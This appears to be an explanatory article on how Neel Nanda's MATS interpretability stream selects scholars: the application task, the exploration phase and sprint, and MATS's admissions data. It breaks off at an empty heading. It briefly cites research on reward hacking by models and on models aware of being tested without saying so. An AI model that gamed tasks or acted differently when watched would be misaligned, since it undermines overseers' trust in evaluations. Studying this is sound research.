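# Neel Nanda's MATS interpretability stream: how scholars are chosen and what he reports about them

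## The stream, its calls for applicants and its cohorts

Neel Nanda's MATS stream trains researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The stream is part of MATS, a larger programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors. Each mentor's group is called a "stream" and has its own research agenda.

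The stream has up to four stages. The first is the application task, in which applicants spend 12 to 20 hours researching a problem of their choice and send Nanda a write-up. Based on the write-ups, he admits about 32 trainees to the exploration phase, five paid weeks online that end with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He then picks about 8 scholars, largely based on the sprint, for the 12-week research phase. They work in person, again in pairs, with the goal of producing a paper, and Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half of his time each week. Scholars often stay on for an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and sometimes to write a second one.

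Trainees whom Nanda does not select may still find a place elsewhere in MATS. According to MATS's page for Summer 2026, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now mentors his own stream, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda could not take.

### MATS

MATS began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, hence its early name, SERI MATS. "MATS" first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, but in an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) expands it as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Nanda said in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that the founders had seen many talented people who wanted to do alignment work and many researchers who would mentor them if someone introduced them. Evan Hubinger, the first mentor, took on about seven people and set aside his Fridays for them.

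The programme supported 58 scholars with 17 mentors in Winter 2022-23, by MATS's count, and planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. It is now an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a compute budget.

For most of its history, MATS chose the mentors and let them choose the scholars. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that they consider mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. This policy allowed Nanda to have an admissions process very different from other mentors'. In Summer 2026, MATS moved to a central review of applicants, but Nanda's process continued alongside it.

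His stream used to make up a larger share of MATS. In Winter 2023-24 he had 10 of the 63 scholars, or about one in six. The plan for Summer 2026 is eight of 120, or one in fifteen.

### From reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability

What Nanda wants applicants to work on has changed since he began, following a change in his view of his field. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output by a procedure learned in training, which nobody wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally hoped to recover that procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

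Nanda's best-known early result came from a very small, one-layer network that he trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining the rotations, using identities from school trigonometry. In February 2023 he told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the core goal of interpretability was to look at a finished network and understand what it does and why, even if understanding a single network took a lot of time.

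In the *Inside View* interview, Nanda put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category and said it might prove impossible. He contrasted it with low-effort methods such as a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. He thought those methods were worth trying mainly because it would be embarrassing if they worked and nobody had tried them.

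He has since moved a long way towards the simpler methods. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for his stream, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024 and more hopeful about what he calls a pragmatic approach. A researcher taking this approach starts from the obstacles to AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) arriving safely, picks out the problems that can be studied in today's models, and uses whatever tool fits. Sometimes that means deep work on a model's internals, and sometimes it means just reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, and editing it to see what changes.

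*MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (Nanda, 2025) included "thinking models", which reason at length before they answer, among the research areas for the summer 2025 cohort. Small public versions had just made these models practical to study. By August 2025 Nanda was telling applicants that he was fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering. He now favoured "model biology", which studies high-level properties of a model's behaviour, and applied interpretability, which tries to do something useful with the tools and checks rigorously that it worked. He still welcomed basic science but held it to a higher standard. He also warned applicants against using complicated techniques where a simple one would do. An applicant who modelled a project on the modular addition work would be following Nanda's 2023 interests rather than his current ones, though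 he remains open to any project that shows strong research skill.

### The calls for applicants

Nanda recruits with a short post on online forums that AI safety researchers read. The August 2025 post for Winter 2026 opens with a summary and the key dates. Most of the rest is questions and answers, including a list of reasons not to apply: the application takes a while, the competition stresses some people, and the events are at bad times for people in Asian time zones.

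The post links to a much longer Google Doc and repeats its key details. The Doc explains the task, how to produce a good application within 20 hours and what a good application looks like, with examples of past successes. It also has a long list of suggested problems, a fuller set of questions and answers, and a summary of changes for returning applicants. Because Nanda can edit the Doc at any time, the dated posts are a more reliable record of what he asked of a particular cohort.

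MATS also advertises the stream, including to people outside AI safety. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), sent to a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, explains that this stream opens before the others to leave time for the exploration phase.

Nanda's application deadline has moved further ahead of the research phase. For Winter 2023-24, MATS set it one week before most mentors' deadlines and about eight weeks before the research phase began. That eight-week gap grew to 18 weeks for Winter 2026 and nearly 23 for Summer 2026. Applicants hoping to start in Berkeley in June 2026 had to submit the task before Christmas, when applications to the other streams had not yet opened.

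### The cohorts

MATS numbers its cohorts in sequence. Wes Gurnee, one of Nanda's first scholars, was in MATS 3.0 (Winter 2022-23), according to the MATS profile *Wes Gurnee*. Summer 2025 is 8.0, Winter 2026 is 9.0 and Summer 2026 is 10.0.

MATS names each cohort after the season of its research phase, so the "Winter 2026" trainees did their sprint in October 2025. No winter is missing between "Winter 2024-25" and "Winter 2026". MATS switched from two years to one in the name, and the only cohort between them was Summer 2025.

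In the table, a dash means that neither Nanda nor MATS appears to have published the information. "MATS" marks a date for the whole programme, given where no separate date for Nanda's stream is known.

| Cohort | Application deadline | Exploration phase | Research phase | Trainees | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022-23 (3.0) | 24 Oct 2022 (MATS) | – | two months in Berkeley (MATS) | – | – |
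| Summer 2023 (4.0) | – | 5–30 June 2023 (MATS) | 10 July–1 Sept 2023 (MATS) | 22 completed it | 9 |
| Winter 2023-24 (5.0) | 10 Nov 2023 | 20 Nov–22 Dec 2023 | 8 Jan–15 Mar 2024 | 30 | 10 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | before 6 Oct 2024 | – | 6 Jan–14 Mar 2025 (MATS) | – | – |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 28 Feb 2025 | – | – | – | 8 |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 29 Aug 2025 | 29 Sept–31 Oct 2025 | 5 Jan–27 Mar 2026 | about 32 planned | about 8 planned |
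| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 23 Dec 2025 | 2 Feb–6 Mar 2026 | 1 June–21 Aug 2026 | about 32 planned | about 8 planned |
| Autumn 2026 (11.0) | 7 June 2026 (MATS) | – | 28 Sept–4 Dec 2026 (MATS) | – | – |
| Winter 2027 | 6 Sept 2026 (MATS) | – | 19 Jan–10 Apr 2027 (MATS) | – | – |

The first row is nearly empty, but the two-step selection probably goes back to that cohort, Winter 2022-23. SERI MATS listed Nanda among its mentors for that winter. In their retrospective on the following summer, Rocket, Gil and colleagues quote Jay Bailey, a Winter 2022-23 trainee who went through Nanda's training and did not get a place in the in-person phase.

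The Summer 2023 figures come from MATS's call for the next cohort, and they agree with what Nanda told *The Inside View* that August, that he had nine mentees. They are harder to reconcile with the programme's totals. Rocket, Gil and colleagues count 69 people in the training phase (the older name for the exploration phase) across all streams and 60 in the research phase, a drop of nine. By the call's figures, Nanda's stream alone dropped by 13. Some of his trainees may have moved to other mentors, or the 69 may not have included all of them.

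The winter 2023-24 cohort is the best documented. Rocket and colleagues report 30 trainees and 10 scholars. These figures exclude 14 auditors, who followed the training knowing that they could not continue to the research phase.

The sizes of the next two cohorts, Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25, can only be guessed. In August 2025 Nanda listed the backgrounds of the scholars in his four most recent cohorts, and the list adds up to 33. If those cohorts run from Winter 2023-24 to Summer 2025, subtracting the known 10 and 8 scholars in the first and last leaves about 15 for the two in between. This guess also assumes that he took scholars in every cohort and counted nobody twice.

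On these numbers, the second cut has become harsher. The share getting through goes from about 41 per cent (9 of 22) to a third (10 of 30) to a quarter (8 of 32). The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts people who completed the phase and the last is a plan. It is also uncertain how closely Summer 2026 followed that plan. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, part of the 2026 admissions analysis, covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in MATS's regular applicant pool, but there may have been others who never applied that way.

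It is unclear whether the exploration phase continued after Summer 2026. In its call for Autumn 2026, MATS announced a shift to three cohorts a year and scheduled the first autumn cohort for late September to early December, but there is no record of an exploration phase for that cohort. The newest call, for Winter 2027, has one deadline for everybody and does not mention a separate schedule for Nanda. MATS said in its calls for Winter 2023-24 and Winter 2024-25 that his applicants followed a different timetable, so the omission is some evidence of a change, but not strong evidence, because his stream had its own announcements for Winter 2026 and Summer 2026. His page on the MATS site still describes him as keen to take on more scholars. The list of Winter 2027 streams beneath that description looks like a general notice that would appear whether or not he was taking part.

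## The application task as a test of research ability

Nanda suggests spending about 12 hours on the application task and sets a limit of 20. Applicants write up what they did and learned, with an executive summary at the front. He allows up to two extra hours for the summary because he values communication and does not want people to rush it. General learning beforehand does not count towards the limit. Applicants may also submit interpretability work they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard.

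*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, includes a comment from Nanda that his admissions process relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews. His call for Winter 2026 does not mention interviews, and he gave himself 18 days between the deadline and the decisions.

The task used to be a little shorter. Rocket and colleagues report that for Winter 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours on "a small open problem", with a maximum of 16 "for fairness".

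### What Nanda looks for

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant picks a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He says he values clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism.

A hypothetical project based on one of his suggestions illustrates the list. In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda asks what happens when a thinking model writes many lines of reasoning before it finds the key idea in a hard maths problem. The model might be making a new guess with each line until it gets lucky, or it might be making steady progress. He also asks what happens if a researcher keeps the first few lines and has the model regenerate the rest.

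Suppose an applicant combines the two questions. She takes 20 maths problems, cuts the model's reasoning at ten points in each, has the model finish it 50 times from each cut, and records how often the answer is right. If the model is getting lucky, the success rate should stay roughly flat until the line with the key idea, then jump. If it is making steady progress, the rate should climb gradually.

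Her taste shows in her choice of question and of maths problems. Nanda warns that the standard sets may be too easy, and a model that always succeeds would give a flat line under either hypothesis. She needs technical skill to get 10,000 completions out of a small public model within the time limit. Pragmatism means counting right answers if that is enough, rather than adding a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler parts).

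Now suppose she averages the 20 curves, sees a smooth climb and concludes that progress is steady. Sudden jumps at different places in the 20 curves would also produce a smooth average, so a sceptical applicant checks the problems one at a time. If the individual curves do jump, a truth-seeking applicant reports that her first conclusion was wrong. A clear writer puts that in the executive summary, next to a graph of a few individual problems.

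### The argument for a work sample

Nanda's case for such a laborious application comes down to three steps:

1. Credentials miss some of the most promising people.
2. A short research project resembles the job.
3. So judging the project is a way to find those people.

Nanda and MATS share the first premise. In its call for Winter 2027, MATS also looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". As evidence, Nanda points out that five of his eight Summer 2025 scholars had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. This shows that he is willing to take newcomers to the field, but not that they would have been rejected on their CVs, since a newcomer to interpretability can have an excellent record in something else.

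Nanda calls the application task "a pretty realistic simulation of doing research". Applicants have to choose a problem and decide what to do when the first result is confusing, which a coding test does not require. He also thinks research taste takes a long time to learn but very little time to use. If he is right, 12 hours may be enough for it to show. But his scholars work for 12 weeks, in pairs and under supervision. A project done alone over a weekend cannot show how somebody takes criticism, or whether they can drop an idea after a month's work on it.

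The conclusion also assumes that Nanda can tell from a write-up how good a researcher the applicant could become. He says he tries to assess potential and not just past achievement, but that the result is "still super noisy". Some of the error is probably bias towards applicants who prepared longer. Preparation time is unlimited, so an applicant who has spent six months on tutorials will usually produce a better project than an equally able one who started last week. Nanda can allow for this only if he knows how much each applicant prepared.

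### The cost to applicants

For Summer 2026, MATS estimated that its general application form would take one to two hours. The task for Nanda's stream takes 12 to 20 hours per applicant, not counting the executive summary.

The gap narrows for applicants who get further. MATS tells Winter 2027 applicants to its empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with models, to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours if they advance to that stage. Individual mentors may then set their own tests. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an application that took 31 hours in total. The main difference is that MATS saves its longer tests for people who have already passed a stage, while Nanda asks everyone for the full project at the start.

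Neither Nanda nor MATS appears to have published how many people do his task, so the total time applicants spend on it is unknown, but we can put rough bounds on it for Winter 2023-24. Rocket and colleagues give acceptance rates from 2.6 to 33 per cent across mentors. Nanda took 10 scholars, so if his rate was in that range, he had between 30 and 385 applicants. A task of 10 to 16 hours would have taken 385 applicants a total of about 3,900 to 6,200 hours, or roughly two to three and a half years of full-time work, and 30 applicants a few hundred hours.

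Rocket and colleagues defend demanding applications in general. They expect most of the programme's impact to come from a small number of exceptional people, and mentors' time is scarce, so they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They accept that this puts off some promising candidates. That is a problem for Nanda's argument, because people with full-time jobs or small children may well have CVs that understate their ability, and they are also among the least able to spare a weekend or two for an application.

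Nanda replies that he designed the task to be worth doing whatever the outcome. He reports that candidates often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they get done, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career. In a comment under *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025), he gives the application as an example of how to try out the field, saying that many people completely new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project for it.

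This is plausible for a beginner, who would have to do a first project at some point anyway, but less so for somebody who already does this kind of research. The evidence is also one-sided, because an applicant who regretted spending the weekend on the task has little reason to tell him. A survey of everybody he rejected would be much better evidence, but there does not seem to be one.

### Language models

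Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use large language models (LLMs) for coding, writing or anything else, because he wants to know how well they will do as researchers, who would have these tools. For Winter 2026 he suggested Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also supplied a file of papers, tutorials and library code to paste into Gemini, about 600,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of their work, and he rejects documents that "read like LLM slop".

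MATS has nearly the opposite rule for general applications. It forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a particular form or test allows it, monitors for violations, and may disqualify offenders. Nanda's policy falls under that exception. The ban suits a general application because its short personal answers reveal little about the applicant if a model writes them. A research project is supposed to resemble the job, so a ban would make it less realistic.

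Since Nanda wrote that advice, AI agents have come to do much of the coding in research, and an agent could run the maths experiment above from a short description. Technical skill therefore separates applicants less than it did. More depends on whether they picked a good question, noticed that an average can hide 20 jumps, and checked what the agent told them. Those are largely the abilities Nanda cares most about, so the change may even improve the task. But an agent can also suggest the question and the check. Nanda cannot tell from a polished write-up who had the idea, and without an interview he cannot ask before the exploration phase begins.

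It is unclear whether Nanda has adapted the task. Ha's notice for Summer 2026 gives dates and numbers of places but does not describe the task. The list of Nanda's posts on the forum LessWrong, up to 3 December 2025, contains no separate call for that cohort.

### Nanda's trainees in MATS's central screening

Summer 2026 offers a partial test of the first premise, because some of Nanda's trainees also applied to MATS in the ordinary way. The results are in a May 2026 analysis of MATS's selection data. The analysis has no named author and is on its own website, separate from MATS's main site, but whoever wrote it had access to the programme's application records.

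Central screening had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. This was a light filter: MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 1,991 of 2,203 applicants who passed. In the second, a language model graded the remaining applications against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one composite score:

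score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). About 600 applicants advanced on their scores, and others got through by special routes. In the third stage, each stream reviewed the applicants who had chosen it and ranked the ones it wanted.

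Before it enters the formula, the research grade is multiplied by a number that depends on how close the applicant's experience is to their chosen streams: 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. A physicist with the same research grade as an interpretability researcher could therefore lose 40 per cent of the largest term in the score. This counts against the kind of outsider Nanda hopes to find, though it may be sensible for a mentor who needs somebody productive in the first week.

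MATS identified 23 of Nanda's trainees in this pool, of whom nine passed the second stage and 14 failed. The table compares them with the other applicants to the empirical track.

| Group | People | Ranked by at least one stream | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's trainees who passed | 9 | 5 (56%) | 2.87 |
| Nanda's trainees who failed | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2.12 |
| All who reached stream review | 791 | 147 (19%) | 2.46 |
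| Failed, with no special route | 892 | 0 | 1.78 |

At first sight, this result supports Nanda's selections. Central screening rejected 14 people he had chosen based on their projects. Streams later ranked those 14 as often as the nine of his picks who passed, and three times as often as the typical applicant who reached review.

This comparison is weak evidence, partly because the groups are tiny. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 27 to 81 per cent for those who passed and 33 to 79 per cent for those who failed, so the true rates could be far apart.

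The rankings may also be Nanda's own. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the rankings of the 14 mostly to his separate process. If they are his, the table mainly shows that Nanda liked some of the people he had already picked. He probably did not make all 13 rankings, since he planned to take only about eight scholars, but he may have ranked more people than he had places for. Arthur Conmy may have interviewed and ranked others, but he would have met them only because Nanda had admitted them.

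The trainees' success could also owe more to their training than to Nanda's skill at choosing applicants. The exploration phase ended on 6 March, and MATS scheduled its admissions decisions to start in the middle of that month. By then the trainees had five weeks of practice and a sprint project that the other applicants lacked.

MATS concludes that the 14 were clearly below the bar, but their mean score of 2.12 is well above the printed cutoff of 0.00. The 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the ordinary way had a mean of only 0.06. Either the printed figures are wrong or there was no single bar, and the claim that these trainees were correctly scored as weak should wait until the discrepancy is explained.

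### Do ordinary applications predict performance?

Mentors' ratings of scholars they have worked with are a better test than a stream's ranking, which is a decision about admission. MATS has such ratings for four earlier cohorts, from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026.

MATS began using CodeSignal, a commercial test of general programming ability, in Winter 2023-24. In that cohort, 40 per cent of the accepted scholars who took the test had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Across three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a 70 to 78 per cent chance of having scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, where 50 per cent would mean that the test did not predict admission. But among the people admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

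This result may miss a real relationship between programming ability and research performance, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Most of them did well on the test, and small differences among good programmers may not matter much. Those who got in despite a poor score probably had some other strength to make up for it. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between two strong applicants by their coding scores, and MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

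MATS also concludes that application data as a whole explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentors' ratings. In its own figures, the share was 8 per cent for Winter 2024-25, 34 per cent for Summer 2025 and 26 per cent for Winter 2026, so a quarter is close to the average (23 per cent) but is not a maximum. The ratings are also imprecise, so no application could predict them perfectly. Mentors score several qualities, but the scores mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors are scoring a general impression.

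These results support Nanda's first premise only in that an ordinary application leaves most of the differences between scholars unexplained. They do not show that a research project would explain more. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a take-home test that Anthropic designed for a large group of streams with shared applications. Among the 87 applicants who took it, the composite score had practically no correlation with test results (0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26). The score and the test therefore seem to have measured different things, at least among people who had already passed the screening. It is still unknown which of them better predicts research performance.

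MATS also doubts that any change in selection would make a dramatic difference, since mentors' average ratings of scholars stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across all four cohorts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors may rate scholars against what they have come to expect.

The most useful figure would be the correlation, from Nanda's own records, between his judgement of each application task and the trainee's performance in the sprint a few weeks later. It would cover only the 32 or so people he let in, so it would not show how many good researchers he turned down.

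## The exploration phase as training and as selection

Nanda uses the exploration phase to find the eight or so people he will supervise, and he also wants it to be worth the time of the 24 or so he will turn down.

### The five weeks

The first three weeks are part-time, and trainees decide how to spend them. They work through tutorials, read papers, go to talks and work together on small research projects that last a few days each. Nanda provides resources and advice but warns that he is one person supporting more than 30 trainees.

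In one cohort, probably Summer 2025, trainees kept a shared list of tasks and signed up for the ones they wanted to try. Some were exercises from ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering, such as building a small language model from scratch. Eight people signed up for an ARENA exercise based on Nanda's modular addition result. Twelve signed up for a more open question, how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, calculates that 105 plus 321 is 426.

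Trainees also added their own ideas. One had found a bug in the code from their application task and wanted to redo the experiment on a larger model. Another replied that they had done something similar for their application, had found an odd way to strengthen or weaken a model's reasoning, and would like to explore it together.

The exploration phase resembles Nanda's general advice to beginners, which is to spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each and try to learn as much as possible per hour. He tells them not to worry yet about original ideas or polished write-ups. The small projects also let trainees try out possible partners.

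The last two weeks are then a full-time research sprint. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sprint from the Winter 2026 cohort. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing what its designers intended. The models were closed, so outsiders could not inspect their internals. Scholars in Nanda's stream can therefore do a sprint without most of the traditional tools of mechanistic interpretability.

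For Winter 2026, the sprint ended on 31 October and Nanda planned to announce his decisions on 6 November, which gave him six days to judge about 16 projects.

### The Winter 2023-24 version

Earlier trainees had a more structured schedule. According to Rocket and colleagues, in Winter 2023-24 Nanda did research live in front of them, brainstormed open problems and lectured on the core techniques. Reading groups covered four well-known papers, and discussion groups considered questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. Trainees also worked on research challenges together and did a lot of pair programming. Nanda still holds talks and other sessions, so the current version differs in degree.

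By then, Nanda's was the only stream with a separate training phase. In Summer 2023, all MATS scholars had four weeks of training, including four discussion sessions for a general course on AI alignment. Rocket and colleagues report that about a quarter went to none of the sessions and only about 15 per cent went to all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told their scholars to give the course a low priority. MATS dropped the course the following winter. Nanda's trainees have a stronger reason to do the work, because most are still competing for a place.

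In Winter 2023-24, 14 people audited the phase though they could not advance, and Rocket and colleagues take their interest as a sign that it is worth doing even without a place at the end. That interest is some evidence, but it shows only what the auditors expected to get from the phase. They were also free to do the sprint, and as far as MATS knows, none did. Their choice therefore supports the value of the talks and reading groups, which have since become less structured, but not the value of two weeks of full-time research for somebody with no chance of a place.

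The figures for this cohort do not quite match. The 30 trainees and 14 auditors make 44 people, but Rocket and colleagues also count 24 trainees who received a stipend and 15 others who took part without one because of limited funding, which makes 39. If all 14 auditors were unpaid, then one trainee was also unpaid and five are missing from the count. Those five may have dropped out or declined the stipend, or one of the figures may be wrong.

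The stipend that winter was $4,800. MATS's 2025 *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists $4,200 in one answer, for scholars who also complete Nanda's training, and $4,800 in the next, for people he rejects after it.

More likely, MATS updated one answer and not the other. The same page gives $14,400 for the 12-week research phase, or $1,200 a week. If "part-time" means half-time, the exploration phase amounts to three and a half full-time weeks, or exactly $4,200 at that rate. The $4,800 figure matches the older cohort. Both may now be too low, since MATS has raised the stipend for its main programme.

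### A longer test

On the same half-time assumption, a trainee spends about 60 hours on preparation and 80 on the sprint. The sprint is at least four times as long as the application task, so Nanda bases his second decision on much more work than his first. The sprint's two weeks are long enough for a pair's first idea to fail and for them to find a better one. Nanda can also see how each person works with a partner.

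The preparation weeks should reduce the advantage of applicants who had already studied the field for months. Most of the Summer 2025 scholars were newcomers, so newcomers can evidently do well in the sprint. But trainees have different amounts of free time in those three weeks, so someone with a job may start the sprint less prepared than an equally able student.

The main weakness of the sprint as a test is that Nanda sees one project and has to judge two people. Suppose that a project is exactly as good as the average ability of the pair, and that he can measure its quality perfectly. Two people who are each a six out of ten will then produce the same project as a nine and a three. The correlation between one person's ability and the quality of the project is

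correlation = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the abilities of the two partners. If trainees pair up at random, ρ is zero and the result is about 0.71. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in individual ability that the project accounts for, which is only half. If strong trainees tend to find each other and ρ is 0.5, the share rises to three quarters.

Nanda mentions that trainees want to form teams, which suggests they have some choice of partner, so ρ is probably above zero. This makes the projects more informative, but it also makes finding a good partner part of the test. A trainee who is shy or misses most of the events could lose a place before the sprint begins.

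Nanda says admission is "largely" based on the sprint, so he has other evidence too. He may also see the same person work with different partners. Gerson Kroiz, who did the reward hacking sprint with Aditya Singh, also did an exploration-phase project with Greg Kocher. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, by Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, presents evidence that a language model can be aware that someone is testing it even when it doesn't write this down. If both projects are good, Nanda has more reason to credit Kroiz than he would after two good projects with the same partner.

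Who did what also matters less if the pair stays together, because scholars work in pairs in the research phase too. In Winter 2023-24, the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects. Kroiz and Singh also kept working together during MATS 9.0, although they had no plans to study the sprint's test environments further. For such a pair, Nanda mainly needs to know how good the two are together. A strong trainee with a weak partner is a harder case, and he does not appear to have said whether he ever takes one member of a pair without the other.

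### Which mistakes to risk

MATS would rather reject a strong candidate than admit a weak one because its mentors have little time. In Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would give up to take one more scholar, and 95 per cent included progress on their own projects in their answers.

Four pairs of scholars, at an hour and a half each, take six hours of Nanda's week. Keeping all 32 trainees would mean 16 pairs and 24 hours a week, and he also runs a team at Google DeepMind. He has to be strict at some point, but the exploration phase lets him delay it. Trainees need much less of his individual attention than scholars do, so he can admit someone with an uneven but interesting application and see how they do. If he chooses the wrong trainee, it mainly costs a stipend of four or five thousand dollars, whereas choosing the wrong scholar fills a place for 12 weeks.

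MATS's preference therefore applies most strongly to Nanda's stream at the second cut, which probably excludes some very good people. Rocket and colleagues say of the programme as a whole that those who narrowly miss a place are "generally quite talented", and the eighth and ninth best of 32 trainees are unlikely to differ by more than his margin of error.

A wrong rejection does little harm to the mentor, but the trainee has by then spent over 150 hours on the application and the exploration phase. It therefore matters a lot whether the five weeks of training are useful in themselves. If they are, a trainee who deserved a place but did not get one has still gained something. If they are not, Nanda saves his own time by using up that of 24 other people.

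### What the other trainees get

Nanda reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with their time. Assuming they work half-time, their three and a half weeks of work would be worth between five and nine weeks of that alternative.

That would be a very good result, but participants rated their own experience, and Nanda does not say how many replied or whether they already knew his decision. He gives the figure when asked about people who do not get through, but it covers everybody. If the eight who advanced all gave high ratings, the median for the other 24 would be somewhat lower. The median also cannot show how many people thought they had wasted their time, because it would be the same whether the least satisfied quarter rated the phase at 1.4 or at 0.4.

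Nanda also reports that five trainees who did not advance in Summer 2025 found other mentors in that cohort through taking part, and that he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Some may have done both. He has not published the number of trainees that year, so the shares below assume that 24 did not advance.

| Outcome | People | Share of an assumed 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Found another MATS mentor | 5 | 21% |
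| Had Nanda's help with a paper | 8–10 | 33–42% |
| At least one of these | 8–15 | 33–63% |
| Neither | 9–16 | 38–67% |

These outcomes are stronger evidence than the ratings, because others could check whether someone got a place with another mentor. Even on the least favourable reading, a third of those he turned down got something substantial. The papers are harder to assess, because Nanda says only that he helped people write them, not that anyone published them. Trainees also do the sprint in pairs, so ten people could mean five papers. Some trainees would have found a mentor or written a paper without the exploration phase, since they were good enough to get into it.

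Work from the exploration phase can continue after it ends. *Steering RL Training* (2025), which compares ways to prevent reward hacking, extends a project from the Winter 2026 cohort. Nanda and Josh Engels, one of his former scholars, advised the work. It came out at the end of December, about two months after the sprint.

For Winter 2026, a trainee who wanted a fallback mentor had to apply before the sprint, unless a mentor made an exception. MATS gave 2 October as the final application deadline, three days after Nanda's exploration phase began and five weeks before his decisions. Some trainees clearly do apply elsewhere, including the 23 in Summer 2026 who went through central screening, and Arthur Conmy's interviews are another route.

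MATS also encourages rejected applicants to reapply. According to MATS, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they pass the early stages more often. This comparison covers the whole programme, not just Nanda's stream, and could mean that returning applicants have improved or that weaker ones don't reapply.

### The costs, and what trainees have said

Nanda says participants in the exploration phase are generally kind and cooperative, but some find the competition very stressful. The lack of structure works very well for some people and badly for others. Most events run from 5 to 8 pm UK time, which was midnight to 3 am in Singapore for most of the Winter 2026 phase. He says trainees can get a lot out of the phase without attending events, but they would miss chances to meet possible partners. People with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the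 preparation, and would probably need two weeks off for the sprint.

Combining training with selection has another drawback. In their account of Summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues observe that scholars can be reluctant to tell a mentor about their problems when that mentor decides whether they advance. MATS therefore offered separate support from staff who had no part in those decisions, but only from the research phase onwards. Nanda's trainees face the same difficulty earlier, and with a lower chance of advancing. A trainee who is confused in the second week would benefit from telling him, but might reasonably prefer to hide it.

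Jay Bailey is one of two former trainees who describe the stream in testimonials published by Rocket and colleagues. Bailey, who did not get into the in-person phase in Winter 2022-23, calls the stream demanding. He says Nanda expects that it won't suit everyone and makes clear that there is no shame in that. The main benefit for Bailey was finding out whether he wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability long term. Trainees can find this out without getting a place, and spending a few weeks on it takes much less time than a year in the wrong job.

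Itamar Pres, a Summer 2023 trainee, writes almost a year later that the training made him more confident in his intuitions and experimental design, but also more sceptical. He singles out the paper critiques, the research walkthroughs and the feedback on his ideas, and says he was still figuring things out during the sprint. Much of what he valued therefore came from the scheduled teaching, which trainees in the current version may get less of.

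MATS chose both testimonials to support its view that the phase was worthwhile, so they show that it can go well for someone who does not advance, but not that it usually does. Independent accounts by trainees, favourable or critical, are hard to find. The lack of public complaints is only weak evidence that people were satisfied, because someone who hopes to reapply, or to work in a small field where Nanda leads one of the best-known teams, has good reason to keep criticism private.

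## What Nanda reports about his scholars, and what the figures show

Each pair of scholars meets with Nanda weekly, for a total of 18 hours over the 12-week research phase. MATS expects each scholar to work 40 hours a week, so a pair works about 960 hours in total, or more than 50 hours for each hour they spend with Nanda.

### What a supervisor adds

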